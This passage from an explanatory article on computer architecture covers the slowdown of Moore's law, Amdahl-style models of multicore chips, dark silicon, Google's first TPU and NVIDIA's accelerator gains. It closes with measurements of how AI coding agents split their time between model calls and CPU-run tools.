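The cause of the recent gains is less certain. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analysed 9,161 SPEC results from 2017 to 2024 and fitted a formula in which performance rises with memory bandwidth to the power 0.72 and clock rate to the power 0.2. By this formula, going from the slowest clock to the fastest would raise performance by only about 22%, while going from the lowest memory bandwidth to the highest would double it. The analysis adjusts for processor family, but a family such as AMD's EPYC covers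 several generations, and later generations have both faster memory and better cores. The formula may therefore overstate the effect of memory bandwidth by including gains that came from better cores.

The textbook's series will now be harder to extend, because SPEC replaced its test programs in 2026. According to ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, there is no official way to convert scores from the 2017 version. When the site ran one copy of the new integer tests on three systems, their scores were 55 to 58% of their 2017-version scores. Ratios that close suggest a rough conversion is possible, but three systems are too few to confirm this.

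### Moore's law after Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling describes how a transistor's behaviour changes as it shrinks, and Moore's law describes how many transistors a chip holds. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise have melted. That was true of chips whose clock rates kept rising. But transistor counts have kept growing in the two decades since voltages levelled off, because designers held clock rates down and used the extra transistors for more cores and larger memories. Adding transistors now speeds up a single thread much less than it used to.

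Transistor counts are growing more slowly too. According to Florida State University's slides, they historically grew by 40 to 55% a year, but the rate has fallen. By 2018 Intel's processors had about a fifteenth of the transistors that Moore's forecast implied. AI chips have stayed closer to the old pace, partly by using more silicon. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and Rubin, in 2026, has 336 billion. That is about a sixfold increase in six years, compared with eightfold if the count had doubled every two years. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so each holds at most about three times as many transistors as the A100.

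New generations of chips also arrive less often and bring smaller improvements. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and Apple, began volume production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025, so the wait has grown from two years to three. These names no longer correspond to any length on the chip. TSMC says the latest step increased density by about 15% for a chip with a typical mix of circuits, whereas a generation under Dennard's rules nearly doubled it.

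On-chip memory is a large part of the reason. The small, fast memories beside a core consist of SRAM, which normally uses six transistors per bit. In the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the previous generation. The cell shrank again at 2 nanometres, but only modestly. Amdahl's formula also applies to area. Memory fills about a third of a Skylake core, so if everything else shrank by half and the memory stayed the same size, one and a half times as many cores would fit on a chip instead of twice as many. However small the other circuits became, at most three times as many cores would fit.

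Cost is the most disputed part of the record. Moore's original 1965 observation concerned the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, argues that Moore's law ended by this standard in 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. The claim relies on estimates from one consultancy, International Business Strategies. Prices also suggest a slowdown, at least for a few years. Thompson shows that processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. Other price data show a slowdown for memory chips and chips made to order, but the evidence for Intel's processors is mixed.

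Fewer companies can now afford to make the most advanced chips. Nineteen could make them in 2001, when the industry's shared forecast of chip technology first appeared, and four could by the time of its last edition in 2015.

People who say Moore's law continues can point to many failed predictions of its end. The textbook cites a 2016 headline in *IEEE Spectrum* reporting a forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. Chips have become denser since then, although part of the gain comes from new transistor shapes and tighter wiring. Mark Bohr of Intel, whom Rambus quotes, accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough but expected new materials and transistor designs to keep progress going. Constantin also grants that the density of the best chips was still growing exponentially if price is ignored. Shrinking might reach its physical limits around 2030, according to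 Constantin, but makers can also stack transistors in layers. Intel was promising ten times the density by 2030 from such methods.

Stacking would keep transistor counts rising without making individual transistors faster. It would also make cooling harder, since several layers of circuits would have to lose their heat through the same surface. A stacked chip could hold more memory and more processors, but the extra processors would not speed up a serial program.

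## Multicore chips and the limit set by power, 2005 to 2012

Intel's desktop processors had two cores in 2005, four by 2007 and six by 2010. In the interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, dates the multicore era from 2004, when Intel made adding cores its main plan for raising performance. At the time, many people expected chips with thousands of cores.

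A core's speed grows roughly with the square root of its area, which is called Pollack's rule after a 1999 talk by Fred Pollack. Doubling a core's transistors therefore makes it about 41% faster, while using the extra transistors for a second core doubles throughput if there is parallel work for both. Under Grosch's law, which Amdahl cited in 1967, one big processor was the better choice. Under Pollack's rule, big cores are a poor use of transistors except for serial work, so the best core size depends on the serial fraction.

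### Dividing a chip among cores

Mark Hill and Michael Marty modelled this trade-off in a 2008 article, *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*. In their model, a chip has a budget of n basic units, each enough for one small core. A core built from r units runs √r times as fast as a small one. The serial fraction of a job on one small core is s. The speed-up over that core depends on how designers divide the units.

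If every core has r units, one core does the serial work and all n/r cores share the rest:

speed-up = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)√r/n)

If one core has r units and the other n − r units are small cores, the large core does the serial work and then helps with the parallel work:

speed-up = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/(√r + n − r))

A chip that can regroup would fuse r units into one core for serial steps and split into n small cores for parallel ones:

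speed-up = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/n)

Hill and Marty's example has 256 units and a job that is 97.5% parallel. The formulas give:

| Use of the 256 units | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One core of 256 units | 16 |
| 256 cores of one unit | 35 |
| About 36 cores of seven units | 51 |
| One core of 64 units and 192 of one unit | 125 |
| Regrouping between one core and 256 | 186 |

With identical cores, the best chip has about 36 of them, although 256 would fit. With unequal cores, it is worth giving a quarter of the chip to one core, mainly to speed up the 2.5% of the work that is serial. Even then, the serial work takes 39% of the running time. Hill and Marty concluded that designers should keep looking for faster cores, even ones that take up a lot of the chip.

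Chips with unequal cores did appear. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, point to ARM's big.LITTLE phone processors, which pair fast cores with slower ones that save power, and to an AMD chip with four CPU cores and 512 GPU cores. The nearest thing to regrouping cores is Intel's Turbo mode, which only raises the clock of one core while others are idle. Fusing 256 small cores into one may not be practical, because if a signal needs one clock tick to cross each core, it needs at least 16 to get from the middle of the chip to a corner.

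### Jobs that grow with the chip

That estimate of signal delay comes from Juurlink and Meenderinck's *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful* (2012). Their main objection, like Gustafson's, was that people use more cores to do larger jobs, such as forecasting the weather over a wider area or decoding video at a higher resolution. Sun and Chen had already made a similar argument against Hill and Marty's pessimism about many cores, which they suspected large manufacturers shared.

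Juurlink and Meenderinck reran the 2008 model with two kinds of growth. In one, the parallel work grows in proportion to n, as Gustafson assumed. They thought this too optimistic for many programs, since video resolution will not rise forever, so in the other it grows only with the square root of n. Applied to the example above, their formulas give these speed-ups for the best chip of each kind:

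| Growth of the parallel work | Identical cores | One large core | Regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 125 | 186 |
| 16 times | 182 | 223 | 250 |
| 256 times | 250 | 251 | 256 |

A large core more than doubles the speed-up of the fixed job. It adds about 22% if the parallel work grows 16-fold, and less than 1% if it grows 256-fold. In both cases where the work grows, the best chip with identical cores has 256 cores of the smallest size.

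As with Amdahl and Gustafson, the two sides agree on the algebra. Growth in the parallel work reduces the job's serial fraction from 2.5% to 0.16% in the middle row and 0.01% in the last, and Hill and Marty's original formulas give the same results when they start from those fractions. Which conclusions apply depends on how much the parallel work grows with the chip. Juurlink and Meenderinck accept the 2008 conclusions for jobs of fixed size. They doubt that a general-purpose chip will run one program at a time, and expect a mix of programs to favour a few large cores and several small ones.

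### Dark silicon

Both versions of the model assume that a chip can run all its cores at once. By 2011 this was doubtful, because with each generation the number of transistors in a given area grew much faster than the power used by each transistor fell. Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay switched off because there isn't enough power to run it.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large this part would become over five generations, from the 45-nanometre chips of 2008 to 8 nanometres. They combined three models:

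- For transistors, they used an optimistic projection from the industry's shared roadmap and a conservative one based on work by Shekhar Borkar, who had warned about heat in 1999.
- For cores, they plotted the speed, area and power of real Intel and AMD processors and fitted curves through the most efficient ones. Points along these curves gave them 100 possible core designs.
- For whole chips, they extended Amdahl's law to include memory delays and bandwidth, and applied it to twelve parallel test programs. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in these programs was parallel.

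The cores on each chip could use at most 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the same as in a four-core Intel processor of 2008. For each program and generation, the group searched for the best combination of cores. They stopped adding cores when area or power ran out, or when doubling the number would raise performance by less than 10%. They counted any unused core area as dark.

The conference slides of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compare the two projections:

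| From 45 to 8 nanometres | Conservative | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 32 times | 32 times |
| Power per transistor divided by | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Clock rate | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Dark share at 22 nanometres | 26% | 17% |
| Dark share at 8 nanometres | 71% | 51% |

(The paper puts the optimistic share at 22 nanometres slightly higher, at 21%.)

The first two rows show that power limits how many cores a chip can run. If the four-core 2008 processor were shrunk to 8 nanometres with its design unchanged, 128 cores would fit in the same area, but 125 watts could run only 18 of them under the conservative projection, or 33 under the optimistic one. Smaller cores help because they use much less power. One of Intel's Atom cores used 1.89 watts, compared with 31.25 for each core of the 2008 processor. But small cores are slow, so a chip made only of them takes longer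 to run the serial part of each program.

The best chips at 8 nanometres were on average 7.9 times as fast as the 2008 processor under the optimistic projection and 3.7 times as fast under the conservative one. Doubling performance every generation would have made them 32 times as fast. The paper's "24-fold gap" comes from subtracting 7.9 from 32. As a ratio, the projected chips fell short by a factor of about four, or nearly nine with the conservative figures.

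The power limit and the programs' limited parallelism both held back the speed-up. When the group kept the power limit but made every program 99% parallel, most programs reached a speed-up of only about 15 under the optimistic projection, and the best case under the conservative one was 6.3. When they kept the programs as they were and raised the power to as much as 500 watts, eight of the twelve never exceeded a speed-up of 10. In a later version of the study, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, the ideal chip at 8 nanometres had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90% of its speed-up.

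Juurlink and Meenderinck's argument therefore solves only half of the problem, because larger jobs can supply the missing parallelism but don't raise a chip's power limit. Their model limits only area, and they left power for later work. The outlook was much better for work that is almost entirely parallel and suits small, simple cores. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a method of drawing scenes by following rays of light, the best 8-nanometre chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

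### What chip makers did

Chips of roughly the 8-nanometre class arrived in 2018, as the study had assumed. Its optimistic projection for clock rates was far too high: a 3.06 GHz core from the 45-nanometre generation would reach 11.78 GHz, about twice the maximum of today's fastest desktop processors. The conservative projection implies 4.1 GHz, the same as the maximum of AMD's EPYC 9996.

Core counts grew more slowly than transistor counts. Hill and Marty noted in 2017 that Intel's server chips had gone from two cores to 28 in a decade, while Apple's MacBook Pro had gone from two in 2006 to only four. They admitted that they had underestimated the effect of the end of Dennard scaling, and wrote that no customer could afford to keep doubling a chip's power.

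Server throughput nevertheless grew faster than either projection. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, AMD's 2026 server line delivers 18 times the throughput of its first EPYC chips from 2017, which is growth of about 38% a year. The study projected 14 to 23%, but it timed single programs, while a server's throughput can come from many separate jobs. The serial fraction therefore matters much less to AMD's number.

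Chip makers also did not keep to a fixed power budget. Tom's Hardware lists the EPYC 9996 at 600 watts, nearly five times what the study allowed for its cores, although that figure also covers memory and connections on the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*, Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm says that the idea of dark silicon assumed fixed power, but mobile chips draw more than they did 15 years earlier, partly because batteries have improved and a larger area sheds heat better. Designers can also divide a processor into several smaller pieces of silicon, which spreads the heat and lets them leave out parts a product doesn't need.

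The projected dark share is harder to check, because a designer short of power can slow all the cores instead of switching some off. Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed that parts of chips had to be switched off, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. AMD's current range shows how slowing the cores reduces the gain from adding more. The EPYC 9966 has 192 cores that normally run at 2.9 GHz, and the 9996 has 256 that run at 2.55 GHz, both at 600 watts. The 9996 has a third more cores but only 17% more clock cycles per second across the whole chip.

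The study was thus right that power would limit multicore chips, but it poorly predicted the chips companies would sell. It assumed that customers would tolerate no more than 125 watts per chip, and operators of large data centres accepted much more. They still have to pay for the extra power and remove the heat, so using more power is a costly substitute for transistors that use less energy.

### More work per joule

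When power is the limit, a chip's speed depends on the energy each operation takes. At 100 watts and a billionth of a joule per operation, a chip performs 100 billion operations a second, and extra transistors don't change that. A circuit that needs a hundredth of the energy per operation performs 10 trillion a second at the same power.

Specialised circuits can save this much because they leave out most of the control work that a general-purpose core does for each instruction. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* cites a thousandfold difference in efficiency between general-purpose processors and chips designed for a single application. But such a chip can't run anything else, and designing one for every program would be impractical. GPUs and other programmable accelerators give up some of the efficiency to handle a wider range of work.

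Dark silicon also made specialised circuits easier to include. If power limits prevent a designer from running another general-purpose core, the area that core would have taken can hold an accelerator that stays off until a program needs it. Hill and Marty gave this as a reason accelerators had become more attractive, and said they had underestimated how many of them chips would include.

Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. Suppose 90% of the energy a job uses goes into one kind of calculation, and an accelerator does that part with a hundredth of the energy. The job then needs 10.9% of the original energy, so at the same power it can finish at most 9.2 times as fast. Even an accelerator that used no energy could not raise this limit above ten. Large gains from specialisation are therefore possible only where a single kind of calculation dominates the job's energy use.

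Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser in 2013 that specialisation and approximate computing, which saves energy by tolerating small errors, both had a lot of potential. Esmaeilzadeh's group had combined the two in an accelerator that replaced frequently used pieces of ordinary programs with small neural networks, which produced nearly the same results using less energy.

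## Neural networks move to specialised chips, 2012 to 2018

Neural networks suit specialised chips unusually well because almost all of their work is matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication also splits into parallel parts far better than most of the programs in the 2011 study of dark silicon. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications, because the result has a million entries and each entry is the sum of 1,000 products. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so with enough hardware they could all happen at once. Adding up the products in pairs would take ten more rounds. In total, the work is about two billion operations, and the longest chain of dependent steps is eleven. The chip can also use each number it fetches from memory in 1,000 multiplications.

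A network's layers still have to run in order, but developers could use extra hardware well by making the layers larger. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry of 2011. AlexNet's developers trained it on GPUs. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) write in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this let the developers train a far larger network in the same amount of time. Gustafson had assumed in 1988 that people would use larger machines in this way, to do larger jobs in the same time.

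According to a summary published by O'Reilly, David Patterson said in a 2018 talk that leading researchers' demand for training computation was growing tenfold a year. No chip improved that quickly, so researchers also had to use more chips or train for longer.

### The energy cost of an instruction

Neural networks had enough parallel work to remove one of the two limits in the 2011 study, which left power. *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) shows where the energy goes in a 45-nanometre chip. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote by NVIDIA's chief scientist, reproduces those figures and adds an estimate for the overhead of an instruction. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

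| Operation | Picojoules | Compared with an 8-bit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 | 1 |
| 8-bit multiplication | 0.2 | 7 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 120 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | 170 |
| Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs | 30 | 1,000 |
| Reading 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 | 21,000 |

An instruction that adds two 8-bit numbers thus spends about a thousandth of its energy on the addition. An adder that used no energy would save almost nothing, which is Amdahl's law applied to energy. Designers can save far more by doing more arithmetic per instruction and per memory access.

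NVIDIA did the first of these by adding more complex instructions. An instruction that performs a single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic and 30 picojoules for overhead, so arithmetic accounts for 5% of the energy. That share rises to 17% for an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results, and to 79% for one that multiplies two small matrices of 16-bit numbers.

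The overhead is larger still in a core that predicts and reorders instructions. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that an addition instruction on one such ARM core takes about 4,000 times the energy of the addition itself. The paper also gives separate figures for the gains from specialisation and parallelism in an accelerator its authors built to compare gene sequences. On an Intel processor, one pass through the program's innermost loop takes 37 clock ticks and 81 nanojoules. The accelerator's circuit does it in one tick and 3.1 picojoules, about 26,000 times less energy. Running the accelerator's 4,096 copies of this circuit together multiplies the speed by another 4,034. Most of the speed comes from parallelism, but a chip could not power thousands of circuits at once if each used as much energy as a general-purpose core.

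Designers divide a chip's area according to the same priorities. In the first TPU, arithmetic takes up 30% of the area, memory for data 37% and control 2% (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). In Intel's Skylake core, control's share is 15 times as large.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The grid of multiply-and-add units at the centre of a TPU is called a systolic array, after the rhythm of a heartbeat. Computer scientists first proposed such arrays in the 1970s. A two-by-two grid is enough to show how one works. Suppose the top row holds the weights 1 and 4, the bottom row holds 5 and 6, and the inputs are 2 and 3. The answers should be 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 26.

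1. Before the calculation starts, the chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. On the first tick, the input 2 enters the top-left cell. The cell multiplies it by 1, passes the result down and passes the input to the right.
3. On the second tick, the top-right cell multiplies 2 by 4 and passes 8 down. The input 3 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 5 and adds the 2 from above. The first answer, 17, leaves the bottom of the column.
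4. On the third tick, the bottom-right cell multiplies 3 by 6 and adds the 8 from above, which gives 26.

The next pair of inputs can follow one tick behind the first, so a full array finishes one set of answers per tick. The first TPU's array has 256 rows and 256 columns. On each tick it takes in 256 new numbers and performs 65,536 multiply-and-adds. It reads each number from memory once and uses it 256 times. The cells need no instructions of their own, and their wires run only to the next cell. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, writes that this cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

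These savings depend on a steady stream of inputs. A single set of inputs takes 511 ticks to pass through the TPU's array, with most cells idle at any moment. A stream of 200 sets takes 710 ticks, so 200 times as much work takes only 39% longer. The array can also be idle between layers. In Google's measurements, the TPU spent an average of 11% of its ticks waiting for earlier results.

Google's engineers estimated that the TPU would run slightly slower on average with a larger array of 512 rows and columns. One network used a 600 by 600 matrix, which the TPU had to process in nine pieces. The larger array would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long to load, so the total time would rise from 18 microseconds to 32.

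### Google's study of its first TPU

Google began the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the number of data centres it needed if ordinary CPUs did the work. Engineers designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. It could run trained networks but not train them, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

For the 2017 study, Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks that represented 95% of the work Google's TPUs did. Two were fully connected networks, in which every output of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Two were recurrent networks, which carry results forward from one step of a sequence to the next. Two were convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs and are common in image recognition. The researchers compared the TPU with two processors that Google used in the same data centres as the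 TPU: an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on an NVIDIA K80 card.

| Network | Share of the TPU's peak rate achieved | Speed against the CPU | Speed against the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 13% | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 11% | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent 1 | 4% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent 2 | 3% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional 1 | 93% | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 15% | 71.0 | 26.3 |

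The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, weighted by how much Google used each kind of network. Fully connected networks weigh heavily in these averages because they made up 61% of the work. If all six networks count equally, the geometric means are 14.5 times the CPU's speed and 13.2 times the GPU's.

The TPU's lead in performance per watt depends on whether one counts the server that each accelerator plugs into. With the server included, the TPU did 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 16 times as much as the GPU, using the same workload weights. Without the server, the figures are 83 and 29.

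The comparison with the CPU overstates the TPU's advantage because the TPU used 8-bit integers while the CPU used floating-point numbers. Google had rewritten one network to use 8-bit integers on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks had gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt would have fallen from 83 times the CPU's to 24 times, still a very large gap between two chips in use at the same time.

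Four of the six networks used only a small part of the TPU's computing capacity because its memory was too slow. To run at full speed, the chip needed to do about 1,350 multiply-and-adds for each byte of weights it read. These four networks, which were fully connected or recurrent, used each one-byte weight once per example in a batch, so with batches of 64 to 200 examples they did only 64 to 200 multiply-and-adds per byte. According to the group's model of the chip, four times the memory bandwidth would have made these networks three times as fast, while a clock four times as fast would have barely sped them up.

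Larger batches would also have kept the array busier, but users were waiting for the answers. For the first fully connected network, the application's developers required 99% of responses to arrive within seven milliseconds. This limit affected the CPU and GPU more than the TPU:

| Chip | Answers per second near the 7 ms limit | Answers per second with larger batches | Response time with larger batches |
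|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 | 21.3 ms |
| GPU | 13,461 | 36,465 | 8.3 ms |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 | 10.0 ms |

The TPU's lead over the GPU on this network is therefore about 17-fold near the limit and 8-fold with the larger batches. This is partly because CPUs and GPUs have circuits that raise average throughput but make the time of any single response harder to predict, and the TPU lacks them. The developers of one recurrent network tightened their limit from ten milliseconds to seven, although some at Google had expected developers to accept longer waits in exchange for larger batches.

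Jouppi and colleagues proposed a "Cornucopia Corollary" to Amdahl's law, which says that a huge, cheap resource can be worth having even if most of it is idle. On the first fully connected network, the TPU used 13% of its capacity but still performed 12.3 trillion operations a second, more than nine times the CPU's floating-point peak. Amdahl had argued that effort to increase parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed keeps up. That conclusion is weaker when arithmetic units are as small and cheap as the TPU's, although the limit on the speed-up is unchanged.

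### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

GPUs became more specialised too. According to Dally, the peak rate of a single NVIDIA chip for running neural networks rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second with the K20X in 2012 to 261 trillion by 2018, a 66-fold increase. Roughly ten years after the K20X, the H100 reached 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times the 2012 rate. The largest jump between 2012 and 2018, nearly sixfold, came with the V100 in 2017. Peake lists the V100 as the first NVIDIA chip with Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices.

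Dally divides the thousandfold gain into four factors:

- Smaller number formats contributed about 16 times, as chips went from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit ones.
- Complex instructions, such as those for multiplying matrices, contributed about 12.5 times.
- Better manufacturing, from the 28-nanometre generation to 5 nanometres, contributed about 2.5 times.
- Sparsity contributed about two times. The chip skips multiplications by zero in networks that developers have pruned so that half the weights are zero.

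Without the improvement in manufacturing, the gain would still have been 400-fold. The Next Platform, a trade publication, also attributes a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing, but it attributes a factor of four to number formats and 100 to architecture. The estimates for formats differ because they include different things. An 8-bit number has a quarter as many bits as a 32-bit one, but a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so an 8-bit multiplier is roughly a sixteenth the size. Energy use falls by a similar factor, from 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication to 0.2 for an 8-bit one, according to Horowitz's figures.

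Energy measurements also show that manufacturing contributed little. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a later paper by Google's TPU team, compares chips from the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations. According to the reading notes *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), the energy needed for a multiplication fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, and the energy needed to read on-chip memory fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. Under Dennard's rules, five generations would have reduced both by a factor of about 150.

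The thousandfold figure compares peak rates in different number formats, so few programs sped up by that much. A program that needs 32-bit precision gains nothing from 8-bit circuits, and sparsity helps only networks that still work well with half their weights removed. Dally's split is also approximate, because smaller transistors made room for the matrix circuits whose gains he counts under instructions.

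### The case for specialised chips and the work they leave out

With general-purpose processors improving so slowly, Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, argued that large gains would have to come from domain-specific chips, their name for programmable accelerators. They gave four reasons why such chips do better:

- One stream of instructions can direct many arithmetic units.
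- Software can plan which data to keep on the chip. A CPU relies on caches, which guess what a program will need next and often use about half the processor's energy.
- The chip can use smaller numbers where high precision is unnecessary.
- Programmers write in specialised languages such as TensorFlow, which describe operations on whole matrices, so software can easily find the parallel work.

Hennessy and Patterson also saw much room to improve ordinary software. In one example, rewriting a matrix multiplication from Python, a convenient but slow language, into C made it 47 times as fast. Using all the processor's cores then multiplied its speed by about eight. With better use of memory and of instructions that handle several numbers at once, the program ran nearly 63,000 times as fast as the original on the same processor.

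Thompson and Spanuth were more worried about work that cannot move to specialised chips. Such chips suit calculations that are highly parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little access to memory and tolerate low precision. Many programs lack these properties. Others have them but have too few users to justify the cost of developing a chip, which in 2018 was about $80 million with the latest manufacturing process or about $30 million with an older one.

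In their model, a buyer weighs the immediate gain from a specialised chip against how quickly general-purpose chips catch up. Suppose the specialised chip is ten times as fast. When general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year for the same money, they would have caught up in about six years. At 8% a year, they would need about 30 years. The slowdown therefore makes specialised chips worth their cost for many more kinds of work.

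Thompson and Spanuth expected this shift to reinforce itself. As buyers with suitable work move to specialised chips, makers of general-purpose processors have less revenue to pay for improvements, so progress slows further and more buyers leave. Work that cannot move is left in what they called the "slow lane". They had good evidence that buyers were moving. By 2018, specialised chips were adding more computing power than general-purpose ones to the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers. Their claim that this would slow general-purpose chips was a forecast. Single-core speeds on Apple's and AMD's chips have since grown by 15 to 20% a year, which is faster than the rates of 2018 suggested but far slower than the yearly doubling in Dally's figures.

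A single job can depend on both a CPU and a specialised chip. In Google's study, the second fully connected network spent 0.76 seconds exchanging data with the host CPU for every second of work on the TPU. If the data exchange and the TPU's work did not overlap, even an infinitely fast TPU would have made the job only 2.3 times as fast.

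## Limits on further gains from specialised chips, 2019 to 2026

The faster an accelerator becomes, the more a job's running time depends on the work left to other processors. Let c be the share of the original running time that an accelerator can take over, and let a be how many times faster it does that share. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/a)

This is Amdahl's formula with the serial fraction replaced by 1 − c, the share of the work that the accelerator can't do, whether or not that work is serial. If c is 90%, an accelerator 100 times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast, and one 1,000 times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast. Switching to the faster accelerator cuts the running time by only 7%. Keeping the slower one and doubling the speed of the CPU that does the other 10% would make the job 16.9 times as fast.

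### CPU time in the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as web search, file editors and test programs. The model writes a command, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. The model runs on GPUs or other accelerators. Most tools run on CPUs, and so does the harness, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the tools. Each step usually needs the result of the one before, so the two kinds of chip take turns.

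AI agents often alternate between calling a model and running tools. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and found nearly one tool execution per call. Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin saw a similar pattern in an experiment described in Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), in which one job led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. The CPUs were nearly idle for long periods and then very busy in short bursts, while some GPUs were overloaded and others were idle. An outside analyst quoted in the article says that tools took at least as long as the model in more than 27% of requests.

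Three other groups measured how agents divide their time:

- Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on five sets of tasks, using open models with 27 and 31 billion weights.
- Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, ran three other agents on programming and research tasks. Their model has 35 billion weights but uses only about three billion of them for each token.
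- Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, ran the same agents on two computers, one of which had a much faster GPU.

The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to their results. It gives the most the whole job could speed up if the model were infinitely fast.

| Measurement | Share of time in tools | Highest possible speed-up |
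|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2–29% | 50 to 3.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 13–48% | 7.7 to 2.1 |
| Raj and colleagues, coding, slower GPU | 25–38% | 4.0 to 2.6 |
| Raj and colleagues, coding, faster GPU | up to 65% | 1.5 |

Much of the spread probably comes from the speed of the model, because when the model runs faster, the tools take up a larger share of the total time. Toolformer, another agent that Raj and colleagues tested, spent 88% of its time in the model on the slower GPU and 77% on the faster one. If the rest of the work took equally long on both computers, the model ran 2.2 times as fast on the faster GPU, but the whole job ran only 1.9 times as fast. The maximum further speedup from better GPUs fell from a factor of 8.3 to 4.3. The two computers also had different CPUs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the GPU.

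Tool time includes both CPU time and time spent waiting for websites, and no chip in the server can shorten the waiting. Yuan and colleagues also counted subagents as tools. Subagents are extra model sessions that an agent starts to handle part of a task. Their highest figure for tool time's share, 29%, came from a set of research tasks on which the average subagent call took more than five minutes. Some of that 29% is therefore model time, which a faster GPU would shorten.

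More CPU cores can help when several tools run at once or several agents share a server. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from two cores to eight cut the latency of a question-answering task by a factor of 13. Four times as many cores would normally cut latency by a factor of four at most, so the two cores were probably overloaded, with tasks queueing for them. Once the queue is gone, the speed of a single core matters more. According to NVIDIA, real agent sessions consist of a long sequential chain with occasional bursts of parallel work, and the chain determines when a session finishes. NVIDIA uses this argument to promote its Vera CPU, which it designed for high speed per core. A server that pairs fast CPU cores with GPUs resembles Hill and Marty's chip with one large core and many small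 ones.

An operator with many users loses less, because a GPU can work for one agent while another waits for its tools. The Azure and Texas researchers designed a server that shifts CPU cores and GPU memory between agents as their needs change. In their tests, it generated 82% more tokens per second. But a waiting agent's text still takes up GPU memory, and agents accumulate a lot of text. Park and colleagues calculated from a commercial platform's records that 25 gigabytes of GPU memory could hold the data for 176 ordinary requests but only 40 agent requests.

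### The accelerator wall

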